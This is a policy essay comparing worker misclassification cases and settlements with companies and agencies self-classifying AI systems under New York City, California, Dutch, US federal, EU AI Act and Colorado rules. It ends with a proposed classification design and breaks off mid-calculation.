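AI has no equivalent of Form 1099. The nearest documents are those that companies or agencies publish about their own systems, and the most closely studied set comes from New York City's Local Law 144. Since July 2023, the city has required employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates.

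New York City's AI hiring law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists the three ways a tool can meet the city's definition: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors.

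Suppose two banks buy the same CV-ranking tool. One weights the ranking at 40% and the interview and references at 30% each, so the law applies. The other weights the ranking and the interview at 40% each, so the ranking doesn't outweigh every other criterion and the law may not apply. A rejected applicant cannot see either bank's weights, and a bank may never have written them down.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched for audit reports and candidate notices in the autumn of 2023. Each spent up to 30 minutes per employer, looking through its website and job listings as an applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 of 391 employers and candidate notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 (about 5%) had an audit report and 12 (about 4%) had a notice. The sample consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it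 is a poor guide to warehouses or restaurants.

These figures don't show that 95% of employers broke the law. The paper lists seven possible reasons for a missing document:

- The employer doesn't use such a tool.
- It doesn't know about the law.
- It has decided that its tool is outside the law.
- It is still looking or waiting for an auditor.
- It has an audit but has chosen not to publish it.
- It sends the notice by email or post.
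- It has published the document somewhere hard to find.

An employer that has posted nothing may be outside the law, may have misclassified itself, or may know it is covered and be failing to comply. An outsider can't tell which, and the researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance." When they contacted employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. Nobody checked whether they were right. One of the other three had stopped using the regulated tools for New York jobs in order to comply, though it used them elsewhere, so it had nothing to post.

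There is some evidence that employers deliberately withheld audit results, which is different from misclassifying a tool. Auditors told researchers in a companion study about clients that had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. An impact ratio compares one group's selection rate with that of the most-selected group, and American regulators treat a figure below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Employers with worse results may have decided that a fine of up to $1,500 a day would cost less than publishing evidence that could be used to sue them.

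### What the Comptroller's audit tested

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement "ineffective". The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. DLA Piper reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies' bias audits and found at least 17 potential problems. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of them never reached the department.

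Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that the city had received no complaints by September 2024. The hotline helps explain this, and applicants are also unlikely to complain about a tool they don't know exists.

Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies came from lists of firms that had already published bias audits. Nearly all of them had presumably accepted that the law covered them. The 17 potential problems therefore concern how well firms complied after classifying themselves as covered, and they reveal almost nothing about firms that had wrongly classified themselves as exempt. A tax office would have the same difficulty if it looked for misclassified drivers only on the payrolls of companies that already treated their drivers as employees.

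The Comptroller's staff searched federal discrimination and consumer cases for other companies that the law might cover, and recommended that the department also look beyond complaints. The department accepted most of the 13 recommendations but refused that one, citing limited resources and no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The lack of evidence is a weak argument because the department waits for complaints and receives few. *Null Compliance* says the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, but the later audit found that the department was allowed to enforce the law proactively and rarely did.

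The department may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decisions are among its priorities.

### California's count of zero

A 2023 California law requires the state's technology department to list every high-risk automated decision system that state agencies use, develop, buy or propose, according to the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision Systems Report* (2026). The state asked the agencies themselves about their systems. "High-risk" covers systems that assist or replace human decisions about matters such as criminal justice, housing, education, jobs, credit and health care.

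The California Department of Technology's *AB 302 High-Risk Automated Decision Systems Report* states that 197 agencies replied in the first round, while others did not, and that none of the replies reported a high-risk system. The department only collected the answers. CalMatters' *State claims there’s zero high-risk AI in California government* reports that the state's chief technology officer said the department didn't know which algorithms agencies used. A commentary in CalMatters (2026) says its writers requested the underlying data and received one spreadsheet with "no" beside each agency.

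A year after reporting that it used no high-risk AI systems, California reported six. Their purposes include estimating prisoners' risk of reoffending, screening unemployment claims for fraud, running remote university exams and detecting students' use of AI, according to HSJ Chronicle's *California Acknowledges Using High-Risk AI Tools*. CalMatters' *California admits using high-risk AI* shows that some of these systems were already in use when the state reported none.

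For those systems, the missing record was a false negative. The agencies had either misclassified them or answered carelessly, and nothing published so far shows which. Most of the other agencies may well have answered "no" correctly, since a small licensing board might have no such system. But the department interviewed only agencies that had come forward, according to the commentary in CalMatters, so six is a minimum. No agency stood to make a profit from answering "no", but avoiding paperwork and awkward questions may have been reason enough.

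New York City's government has a similar weakness. City & State (2026) reports that the city relies on its agencies to say which AI tools they use, although the city's latest annual report listed a record number of tools.

### A wider question in the Netherlands

In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), which checks government spending and performance, asked 70 government organisations about all their AI systems instead of only risky ones. All 70 replied, according to the full Dutch report, *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*. They listed 433 systems that they were using or had used, of which 120 were in regular use and 167 were experiments.

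Because the auditors had a full list of AI systems, they could check the government's public Algorithm Register against it. Only 5% of the systems, or about 22, were in the register, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024). Even if all of those were in regular use, about 98 other systems in regular use were missing.

Many of these gaps could be true negatives. DataGuidance's *Netherlands* notes that not every system had to be in the register, and an experimental tool for sorting internal email probably didn't belong there. But for more than half of the 433 systems, the organisations said they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks. A blank entry may therefore mean that nobody seriously tried to classify the system, rather than that someone correctly left it out or deliberately chose the lighter category.

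The Court of Audit concluded that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk. That incentive is a reason to check the labels, but it doesn't show how many are wrong. The organisations also supplied the list of systems, and NL Times (2024) reports that it left out military and intelligence systems and employees' ad hoc use of programs such as ChatGPT.

### The American federal inventories

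Most American federal agencies outside defence and intelligence publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses and label those that need extra safeguards. In the 2024 inventories, agencies listed more than 1,700 uses and labelled 227 of them, about 13%, as affecting people's rights or safety.

In April 2025 the White House budget office replaced those labels with a single one, "high-impact". It applies when an AI system's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or other significant effect on rights or safety. Some uses are presumed to be high-impact, but an agency can decide that a particular one is not. The 2025 inventory form has a separate answer for these cases, so readers can tell them apart from uses that were never presumed high-impact.

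That answer is close to an exemption declaration under the AI Act, and it is an obvious place for an auditor to start, but it doesn't show that the agency was wrong. An agency can argue that a score wasn't the "principal basis" for a decision because its staff considered the score along with everything else, which is the same argument that New York City's weights allow.

If a use is missing from the inventory, there is no label to check. The agency may not have the system, may have lawfully withheld it, or may have failed to report it. A failure to report is a realistic possibility, since a GAO review in December 2023 found incomplete or inaccurate entries in the inventories of 15 of 20 agencies.

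### The fight over Article 49(2)

The EU nearly abolished its list of AI systems that providers have classified as not high-risk. Under Article 49(2) of the AI Act, a provider that declares a system exempt in writing must also register it in an EU database. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed removing this registration requirement as part of a package to simplify the Act. Providers would still have had to document their reasoning and show it to an authority on request.

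The Commission argued that registration had a cost and covered systems that posed no significant risk. But the cost was tiny. Access Now's *A call to EU legislators*, a joint letter against the deletion, quotes the Commission's own estimate of at most 2.5 working hours, or €100, per company.

*AI Omnibus* (2026), from the digital rights network EDRi, counts 60 signatories to that letter, including public authorities and individuals. The signatories made three objections. Authorities would not know how many companies had exempted themselves, and could not notice if one country had 3,000 exemptions and another had six. Providers could leave the high-risk category without being noticed and undercut competitors that complied. The public, including people affected by a system, would lose the information they needed to challenge an exemption.

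The first objection seems the strongest. An authority's right to request a document is of little use if it doesn't know the document exists. The Commission also assumed that providers were correct when they declared that their systems posed no significant risk, but registration exists partly to help others check those declarations.

The legislators kept the duty but shortened the entry. The European Parliament and Council called registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" in the July 2026 regulation, then deleted two of the nine items that a provider had to supply. One was a short summary of the grounds for the exemption, and the other was the list of member states where the system was available. The entry still shows:

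- who the provider is, with contact details, and who represents it or files on its behalf;
- the system's trade name and any other reference needed to identify it;
- its intended purpose;
- which of the four conditions in Article 6(3) the provider relies on;
- whether the system is still on the market or in service, or has been withdrawn or recalled.

The CV-ranking company's entry might therefore describe a tool that "helps employers organise applications" and cite condition (d), preparatory tasks. A journalist could find the entry and compare the description with the company's advertising, but could no longer read why the company considered ranking preparatory. An authority in Portugal could not tell from the entry whether Portuguese employers used the tool.

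AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, a critical analysis by several European organisations, welcomes the decision to keep the register but objects that outsiders will have less information for checking classifications. The criticism is fair, especially because providers must write out their reasons anyway and could summarise them in little extra time. Still, an authority can use the remaining items to find a declaration and then demand the full assessment, so the register keeps most of its value to authorities.

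The public will not see entries for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control, which go into a restricted part of the database. The database will omit products like "document search for business" whose makers claim they fall outside Annex III altogether, so a missing entry will be as ambiguous as a missing bias audit in New York.

### How an authority reopens a declaration

Article 80 lets a national market surveillance authority, the body that polices products already on sale, overturn a provider's exemption if the authority has sufficient reason to doubt it. Anyone can supply a reason by filing a complaint. The authority can also make its own checks. Article 80 mentions the EU database as a source for these checks, which is another argument against abolishing the entries.

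Suppose an authority searches the database for recruitment tools that rely on condition (d) and finds the CV-ranking company, which promises on its website to find each employer's best hire. The authority requests the written assessment, which doesn't mention ranking. Under EU product law it can also buy a copy of the tool anonymously, so an inspector submits 200 invented CVs and gets them back in order of merit. This would be strong evidence that the tool evaluates applicants, and the authority might not need to visit any employers.

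The authority then judges the classification against the conditions in Article 6(3) and the Commission's guidelines. If it finds that the tool is high-risk, it orders the company to comply by a deadline. The company must correct every copy of the tool on the EU market. If the tool is in use in other countries, the authority must inform the Commission and the other member states. If the company does too little, the authority can restrict the tool or take it off the market.

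For some systems, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, makes the decision. The 2026 regulation gives it exclusive responsibility, with exceptions, when the same corporate group develops both the system and its underlying model. A national authority that suspects such a system can ask the AI Office to act, and should be told within four months whether it will.

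Article 80 applies only when the provider has relied on Article 6(3). If the provider has instead claimed that its software is not for recruitment at all, the authority has to use its general powers and has no declaration to start from. It might do better to check the customers' records. EU data protection law often requires an employer to assess the privacy risks before it uses software to profile applicants. If a supermarket's assessment describes a tool that scores candidates, but the provider sells it as document search, an inspector has a discrepancy roughly like those the GAO found by matching Form 1099 with tax returns.

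## Penalties, settlements and changes to the rule

When an authority or court finds that a firm has used a false label, the firm may have to pay, but it doesn't always have to change the label. In several well-known American cases, the company paid and its workers remained contractors. Some companies also campaigned to change the rule they were accused of breaking.

### What five companies paid

In the late 1980s Microsoft used freelancers as software testers and editors, often for years at a time. The IRS decided around 1990 that they were employees for tax purposes. Microsoft paid the overdue tax and gave some of them jobs, but it told many others to work through temporary agencies, which became their employers on paper. A group of the workers sued in 1992 for benefits that Microsoft's staff received, chiefly the right to buy its shares at a discount. Microsoft settled in 2000.

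The table compares that settlement with four later cases. The amounts per worker are simple divisions, before lawyers' fees.

| Case | Amount | Per worker | Timing | Did the workers' status change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2000 | $97 million | About $8,000 to $12,000 | Up to 13 years after the work | For some, whom Microsoft hired |
| FedEx Ground, California, 2015 | $228 million | About $99,000 | 8 to 15 years after the work | Not through the settlement; FedEx had already moved to small firms that employ the drivers |
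| Uber, New Jersey, 2022 | $100 million, all to the state | About $340 | 4 to 8 years after the work | No |
| Uber and Lyft, Massachusetts, 2024 | $175 million | No reliable count of drivers | 4 years after the state sued | No |
| Glovo, Spain, 2022 fine | €79 million, which Glovo contested | About €7,400 | Riders became employees in 2025, about 4 years after the Riders' Law | Yes |

The FedEx drivers received the most by far, partly because they had worked full time and paid for their own vans and fuel, and an appeals court had already ruled that they were employees. New Jersey's case was about unpaid unemployment contributions for nearly 300,000 drivers, many of them part-time. Levine reports that the state first demanded $649 million. The final deal paid nothing directly to drivers and covered only 2014 to 2018, so New Jersey could bring the same claim for later years after another long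 investigation.

Delay also reduces what a penalty costs. For a company that earns 7% a year on its money, paying $100 ten years late is equivalent to paying about $51 on time. Interest and extra damages can cancel that advantage, but a settlement may include little of either.

Spain's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that a Glovo rider was an employee, and the Riders' Law followed in 2021, but Glovo kept using self-employed riders. The 2022 fine covered about 10,600 of them, and inspectors imposed more fines later. Spain also amended its criminal code so that employers who persist with false contracts after an official order can face prison. In December 2024, the day before its co-founder was due to testify in a criminal investigation, Glovo announced that it would employ its riders in Spain. The timing suggests that personal liability mattered, though mounting fines and unpaid contributions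 could have been enough to prompt the change.

### Settlements that leave the label alone

Levine, who works on such cases for the District of Columbia's attorney general, warns against settlements that create a "third category" of workers who get some of an employee's benefits but remain contractors, whatever the facts of their work. She counts the Massachusetts deal as one of these, along with a $328 million settlement that New York reached with the same two companies in 2023.

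Massachusetts drivers now get at least $32.50 for each hour of "engaged time", which runs from accepting a ride to dropping off the passenger. They also get paid sick leave, accident insurance and, if they work enough, money towards health insurance. But Levine cites research that drivers spend about 34% of their working time waiting for an offer, which reduces the $32.50 to $21.45 for each hour of work. A driver whose expenses exceed about 30% of that earns less than the state's $15 minimum wage. Levine uses a drivers' campaign group's estimate that expenses take 49%, which would leave $10.94.

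She calculates that the state gave up at least $16.5 billion. Most of that comes from tripling three years of unpaid waiting time and expenses, as Massachusetts law does for late wages. The total probably overstates what drivers would have received, since the state had not yet asked for damages on their behalf and the expense estimate is uncertain. But her figure for waiting time in 2023 alone, before tripling, is $736 million, about four times the settlement.

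As part of the settlement, Uber and Lyft agreed to drop a ballot measure they were backing that would have made drivers contractors by law. The attorney general argued that winning in court would have achieved little if voters had then passed the measure. Levine replies that a ruling would have been the first of its kind and would have exposed the companies to billions of dollars in liability. After what had happened in California, the attorney general's fear was reasonable. Still, other companies could conclude from the deal that threatening a ballot campaign is a good way to settle cheaply.

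Other settlements dealt with the label more directly:

- Qwick, which supplied restaurants with contract staff, agreed in San Francisco to make its workers employees.
- Handy, a home-services company, agreed to let workers set their minimum rates and turn down jobs freely, and to stop tracking their location in real time. That made the contractor label more accurate.
- Arise, a customer-service company, paid $3 million and left the District of Columbia. Months later it settled with the federal Labor Department for the same sum, without significant changes to its business.

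When benefits depend on hours, companies can also find new ways to avoid providing them. New York City set a minimum pay rate for drivers that accounted for waiting time. According to Levine, the companies began locking drivers out of their apps at irregular hours, which reduced recorded waiting time.

### Arbitration, one worker at a time

Few workers can now bring a case like the FedEx drivers'. In 2018 the US Supreme Court confirmed that employers may require workers to take disputes individually to a private arbitrator. Levine reports that arbitration clauses and class-action waivers bind more than half of the private-sector workforce.

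Suppose the delivery company misclassifies 200 drivers and saves $1.85 million a year. Each driver loses $5,000 a year in overtime and can normally recover twice that under federal wage law. If all 200 won together, the company would owe $2 million for each year. If they had to file separately and only four did, it would owe $40,000, about 2% of what it saved.

When one worker wins in arbitration, other workers gain little, because arbitration is secret and sets no precedent. Two Arise workers won awards in 2015 that found they were misclassified, but most of their colleagues' circumstances stayed the same for nearly a decade, until the District of Columbia sued.

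Lawyers have partly countered arbitration clauses by filing thousands of claims at once. Companies usually pay most of the arbitrator's fees, so this can be very expensive for them even before anyone wins. Shortly before its 2019 stock market launch, Uber said it expected to pay $146 million to $170 million to settle with most of the 60,000 or so drivers who had filed such claims or planned to. That is roughly $2,500 per driver, including lawyers' fees, and the drivers remained contractors. Some transport workers are also exempt from the federal arbitration law, and a federal appeals court held in 2020 that the exemption included Amazon's Flex delivery drivers.

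Public authorities can sue regardless of what a worker has signed, but they have limited staff. Levine wrote in early 2025 that the federal Labor Department had never sued any of the largest gig companies. She cites an estimate by the economist Anna Stansbury that, under existing penalties, a typical firm would need to face a 48% to 83% chance of detection by the department, or about a 25% chance of a successful private lawsuit, to obey American wage law. Private lawsuits can therefore deter firms at a lower probability, but class-action waivers make them less likely.

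### Section 530 and the price of coming forward

The Section 530 safe harbour gives misclassifying firms separate protection from back taxes. Congress passed it in the Revenue Act of 1978 as temporary relief, after businesses complained that the IRS was reclassifying workers too aggressively, and made it permanent in 1982. It covers even workers who are clearly employees, if the firm meets three conditions:

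- It filed the required information returns, such as Form 1099.
- It has consistently treated these workers, and others in similar jobs, as contractors.
- It had a reasonable basis for doing so, such as a court decision, a past audit or a longstanding practice in its industry.

The consistency condition discourages firms from correcting their mistakes gradually, because a firm that puts a few drivers on the payroll can lose its protection for the rest. A firm can also defend itself by pointing to industry practice, and since 1996 it has never had to show that more than 25% of its industry follows the practice. If enough courier firms misclassify their drivers for long enough, the misclassification can protect them from back taxes. Congress fixed a problem with the audit defence in 1996, so that an audit begun after that year protects a firm only if it examined how the firm classified the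 workers in question.

Section 530 also bars the IRS from issuing regulations or revenue rulings on who counts as an employee for employment tax. The agency could publish its 20 factors in 1987 only because that ruling concerned technical specialists, whom Congress had just excluded from Section 530's relief. The law protects firms that make reasonable mistakes while stopping the IRS from issuing formal guidance that might prevent those mistakes.

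Since 2011, the IRS's Voluntary Classification Settlement Program has offered a discount to firms that agree to treat workers as employees from then on. A firm pays 10% of one year's employment tax, calculated at a reduced rate. It pays no interest or penalties, and the IRS doesn't audit its classification of those workers in earlier years. For a driver earning $50,000, the reduced rate of 10.68% gives $5,340, so the firm pays $534. To qualify, the firm must have filed Form 1099 for the previous three years, and the IRS can't be auditing its employment taxes.

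A firm that waits for an audit generally gets a worse offer than one that comes forward. It pays 25% of the tax for the year under audit if it has a plausible claim to Section 530 relief, and the full amount if it clearly has no such claim.

But a company that qualifies for Section 530 can keep treating its workers as contractors and pay nothing, so it has no financial reason to volunteer for the programme. The programme also covers only federal employment tax. Drivers reclassified as employees might claim overtime for their earlier work, and the agreement with the IRS would not stop them.

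### California's exemptions and Proposition 22

California changed its ABC test within a year of extending it. An amendment in September 2020 increased AB5's exemptions to more than 100 occupations and business relationships. It exempted many musicians and translators, and removed the limit of 35 pieces a year for freelance writers.

Many of these people had asked to be left out. Freelance journalists had challenged AB5 in court because the cap threatened work they had chosen and wanted to keep. In a 2023 government survey, about 80% of American independent contractors preferred their arrangement to a traditional job. This explains why workers as well as companies resist a strict test, but the figure includes estate agents and consultants as well as drivers, so it doesn't measure what misclassified workers want. Palagashvili adds that independent work matters especially to people with caring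 duties and those between jobs.

The exemptions met some of these objections, but each created a new boundary for firms to dispute. They also went to groups that could organise and lobby, but those groups did not necessarily have enough bargaining power to do without protection.

Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and other app-based companies spent about $200 million campaigning for Proposition 22, a California ballot measure. This was roughly ten times what their opponents spent, and the measure passed in November 2020 with nearly 59% of the vote. Levine cites an estimate that Uber and Lyft alone would have owed $413 million in California unemployment taxes for 2014 to 2019 if their drivers had been employees. The campaign cost about half that amount, so changing the law can be cheaper for a large enough firm than complying with it.

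Under Proposition 22, drivers are contractors if they can choose their hours, refuse jobs and work for competitors. In return they get:

- at least 120% of the minimum wage for engaged time, plus an allowance per mile;
- money towards health insurance if they average at least 15 engaged hours a week;
- insurance against accidents at work.

If a driver waits for 34% of her working time, a guarantee of 120% of the minimum wage for the rest comes to about 79% of the minimum wage across all her hours, before the mileage allowance and expenses. This is a floor, and many drivers earn more. But drivers have reported that companies don't always keep even these promises. Levine argues that drivers have almost no recourse, because they have signed arbitration clauses and can't turn to the state's employment authorities.

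A union and several drivers challenged Proposition 22 on the ground that the state constitution gives the legislature power over workers' compensation. In July 2024 the California Supreme Court unanimously upheld the measure, ruling that voters can use that power too. The court did not decide whether the drivers would have been employees under the ABC test.

Palagashvili would rather let companies offer benefits without affecting a worker's status. At present, a company that contributes to a contractor's pension or health insurance may create evidence that she is an employee, so it has a reason to offer nothing. This is a flaw in the multi-factor tests, but a voluntary scheme would let the company decide how much to give. Levine would instead make employment more flexible, for example by giving employees the right to request different hours or receive notice of schedule changes.

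### Federal rules since 2021

In January 2021, under the first Trump administration, the US Labor Department issued a rule on employee status under federal wage law that gave most weight to two "core" factors, control and the opportunity for profit or loss. In January 2024 the Biden administration replaced it with one that weighed six factors, none of them decisive. The National Law Review's *U.S. Department of Labor Will No Longer Enforce Independent Contractor Rule* (2025) reports that the department, under the second Trump administration, stopped enforcing the 2024 rule on 1 May 2025, although the rule still applied in private lawsuits.

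The department proposed a return to two core factors in February 2026 and received more than 16,000 comments. It announced the final version on 19 November. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Employee or Independent Contractor Status Under the Fair Labor Standards Act* (2026), the rule takes effect on 22 January 2027 and includes 14 worked examples, some about platform workers and truck drivers. It doesn't affect tax law or state law, so the ABC test still applies to a driver in California.

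Levine expects that the 2021 approach would have given strong weight to a driver's freedom to choose her own hours, which favours the company. The 2024 rule left more room to consider other factors, including powers the company had but didn't use.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) welcomed the new rule and said its clarity would let employers "hire independent contractors with confidence". *Department of Labor proposes new rule*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with links to trade unions, called the proposal a weaker standard that would make misclassification easier. Both may be right, since a rule that reassures firms that use genuine contractors also reassures some that misclassify employees.

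The department expected the proposal to create 250,000 to 750,000 new contracting relationships and about $87 billion in extra earnings over ten years. Palagashvili explains that the department drew on her AB5 study to assume these would mostly be new work rather than existing jobs relabeled. That study is weak support for such a large figure because of the problems with its comparison states. Palagashvili treats the projection as a rough illustration.

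These changes have limited effect on court cases because judges interpret the statute for themselves. But a firm that relies in good faith on the department's written interpretation can have a complete defence against wage claims, even if a court later rejects that interpretation. A looser rule can therefore protect a company while it is in force. Frequent changes also weaken the longer-term threat, because a company that expects to lose under one administration's rule can wait for the next.

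### Colorado rewrites its AI law

Colorado's 2024 AI Act was one of the first broad state laws on AI, and the legislature replaced it before anyone had enforced it. The Act put duties on developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, meaning those that made a consequential decision, such as whom to hire, or were a "substantial factor" in making one. A substantial factor was something generated by AI that assisted in the decision and could change its outcome. The CV-ranking tool would easily have qualified, because its ranking could change who got the job even though a recruiter might ignore it.

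Colorado's 2024 AI law was due to take effect in February 2026, but the legislature postponed it to 30 June (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado’s AI Landscape*). Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the law in federal court, and the court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). On 14 May the governor signed a replacement. Its sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, said of the original, "It was pretty aggressive" (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026). The replacement is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, unless xAI's case delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

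The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision. The technology's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. The test now depends on a system's actual effect on a decision rather than its potential effect, so an employer can argue that its recruiter would have chosen the same person anyway.

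Developers can also limit their duties through how they describe their product. They must provide documentation only if they marketed, configured or licensed the technology for such decisions. If the CV-ranking company sells its tool as "document search for business" and its contract forbids use in hiring, it has a good argument that it need not provide documentation to a customer who ranks applicants anyway, though the customer still has its own duties.

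In employment, the new AI law covers only decisions that create or may create an employer-employee relationship. A delivery company that uses software to choose its drivers and calls them contractors can therefore claim that neither wage law nor the AI law applies. The claim fails if the drivers are employees under the state's wage statute, but someone has to prove that first, so a company that misclassifies its drivers could also use that label to avoid the AI law.

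The replacement law also requires less. According to Scace, the 2024 law required deployers to take various steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination, while the new one focuses mainly on notices. Rejected applicants can get an explanation, ask for corrections to their data and request a human review where that is commercially reasonable. Because the new duties cost less to meet, avoiding them with a false label saves less money. Misclassification may therefore fall, but partly because the stricter category now offers less protection.

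### Colorado's draft presumption

The legislature let the attorney general define "materially influence" more precisely, including through presumptions. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the office published draft rules on 11 August 2026 and took comments until at least 26 October. By 1 January 2027, it must adopt the rules that the Act requires.

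The August draft offered two standards for rebutting the presumption. The law blog Byte Back (2026) said the second would make it easier for a company to claim that its technology was outside the law. The attorney general chose the second in October, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, which Crenshaw (2026) submitted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. Under that draft, an output is presumed to influence a decision if it concerns the applicant, the decision-maker reviewed it, and it is consistent with the result. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* explains that a recruiter who hires from the top of a ranked list would trigger the presumption.

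Crenshaw objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, because a careful recruiter who reads every CV and happens to agree with the software would trigger it too. That is true, but the recruiter could rebut the presumption with evidence of her independent review, which the employer is best placed to keep. If the draft survives, an employer with no records would find it hard to escape the law, whereas the EU's AI Act leaves unclear who loses when records are missing.

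Businesses want a narrower test. CCIA (2026), a technology trade group, prefers California's rules on automated decisions, which apply only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Under that wording, the employer with the CV-ranking tool could probably avoid the rules just by having a recruiter take a real part in each decision.

Enforcing even a strong presumption takes staff. The Colorado General Assembly provided $46,190 for the first year, assuming that the attorney general's department would need 0.4 of an extra full-time employee. Applicants can't sue under the Act. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation if a fix is possible, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. As with Article 80 of the EU's AI Act, a company that can pass off its choice as a mistake risks little more than having to comply later. Crenshaw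 reports that the department has also said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust, and complains that this promise isn't binding.

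## A classification design for AI rules, tested on three cases

Colorado's draft presumption has few staff to enforce it, and California's stricter ABC test usually has no effect until a driver sues. A rule with only one strong part leaves firms an easy way around it, so a better design would combine several parts that make up for each other's weaknesses.

The design below does this for AI. Most of its parts come from existing laws or published proposals, but the combination and some of the details are new.

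### Proposals for outside review

Davidov's proposal for employment law goes the furthest. An employer would have to treat every worker as an employee unless a government system first authorised it to treat her as a contractor. The employer would answer questions online about how she really works, and software trained on past court decisions would predict how a court would classify her. The system would authorise contractor status only if it predicted at least a 51% chance that she was a contractor. She would receive the employer's answers and the result, and could confidentially request a reassessment based on her own account. Either side could still go to court, which would ignore the prediction.

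Davidov thinks a presumption of employment does little by itself, because it matters only in close cases that reach court, and few cases do. Authorisation would change what an employer may do on the worker's first day. It should also affect employers who consider themselves honest, because after an official refusal they would find it much harder to excuse using the cheaper label.

In 2008 Christopher Buscaglia proposed that officials examine each application. Davidov considers this unrealistic because there are so many contractors, and relies on software instead. He cites a study in which software predicted Canadian decisions on employee status with more than 90% accuracy. This approach can't yet be used in AI law because the Canadian software learned from a large body of judgments, and the AI Act's high-risk rules, which don't apply yet, have produced none.

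Yew and colleagues suggest that the EU consider requiring independent third parties to carry out AI risk assessments, to close what they call the "self-grading loophole". They acknowledge that the AI Act's recitals favour limiting outside assessment for now because certifiers have little experience with AI.

The Act does require prior approval in one area. Police who want to use live facial recognition in public need authorisation from a judge or an independent authority, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). In an emergency they can start first, but they must apply within 24 hours and delete everything if the authority refuses. Prior approval works for a small number of serious cases, but it would be slow and expensive for every piece of office software involved in a listed use.

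### The parts of the design

Under the design, a system with a listed use is high-risk unless its provider proves all three of these conditions:

- The system has no material effect on decisions about individual people.
- It doesn't profile anyone.
- Customers actually use it for its stated purpose.

To claim an exemption, the provider publishes a declaration before the first sale. The exemption starts immediately but remains provisional. An authority can audit it at any time, and gaps in the evidence count against the provider. A provider that wants certainty can request a binding ruling first.

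| Part | Where it comes from | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption of coverage | Annex III and the ABC test | The provider has the burden of proof in every later dispute |
| Three conditions, all required | Article 6(3) for the first two; the ABC test for the structure | Proof of actual use |
| Public declaration signed by a named officer | The AI Act's register; the certificates that American executives sign for company accounts | Personal responsibility for a classification |
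| Binding advance rulings | The IRS and South Korean procedures | Unions and equality bodies can request one |
| Random audits | Davidov's expert checks on a random sample of decisions | The results help set the fines |
| Penalties that separate error from concealment | Article 80 | Leniency depends on having published accurate facts |
| Correction period | Article 80 and the IRS settlement programme | A better deal for providers that come forward |
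| Reclassification after changes | The AI Act's rule on significant design changes | Fixed triggers and expiry dates |

The first two conditions are close to one interpretation of the current law. Yusifli (2025), in *Labour Rights and the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, argues that to be exempt, a system must fit one of the four exceptions in Article 6(3), pose no significant risk, have no material influence on decisions and do no profiling. The European Commission's draft guidelines are more lenient, so the design would probably need new legislation.

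### What the provider has to prove

Material effect is the hardest condition to test. Yusifli warns that workplace AI may come as separate modules that each take over part of a manager's decision, making it hard to assess any one module's influence. An experiment on all the modules together would avoid much of the argument over how much each one matters.

Suppose the provider gives two groups of recruiters the same 200 CVs. One group sees them in the tool's order and the other in random order. If the tool has no material effect, both groups should shortlist the 20 candidates it ranks highest about equally often. If the first group shortlists 60% of them and the second 30%, the order matters, even if every recruiter believes she made up her own mind. The test also answers the complaint that Colorado's presumption punishes recruiters who merely agree with the software, since independent agreement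 would appear in both groups.

Nobody can prove actual use before the first sale, so at that stage the provider would show what the product allows and how it plans to check actual use. Within six months it would add evidence such as usage logs or a customer survey.

The declaration should ask for facts before conclusions. Schnitzer and colleagues tested a classification tool and found that people answered more confidently when a system's purpose, functions and context were clear. They recommend asking about inputs and outputs, intended purpose, users and human oversight. The declaration could also ask whether the software ranks people. If the CV-ranking company truthfully answered "yes", readers would see that its exemption was doubtful, and a "no" would be good evidence that it was concealing what its software does.

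An officer who has to sign will want to see the evidence, and asking for it creates an internal record. Glovo's change of course in Spain suggests that executives take personal liability seriously. The signatory should be a senior executive, because otherwise companies will have a junior employee sign.

### How many audits, and how large a fine

Suppose providers file 1,000 declarations and 200 are false. An authority audits 50 at random, and its audits always reach the right answer. It should find about 10 false declarations and estimate the false rate at 20%, with a 95% margin of error of

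1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 50) ≈ 0.11,

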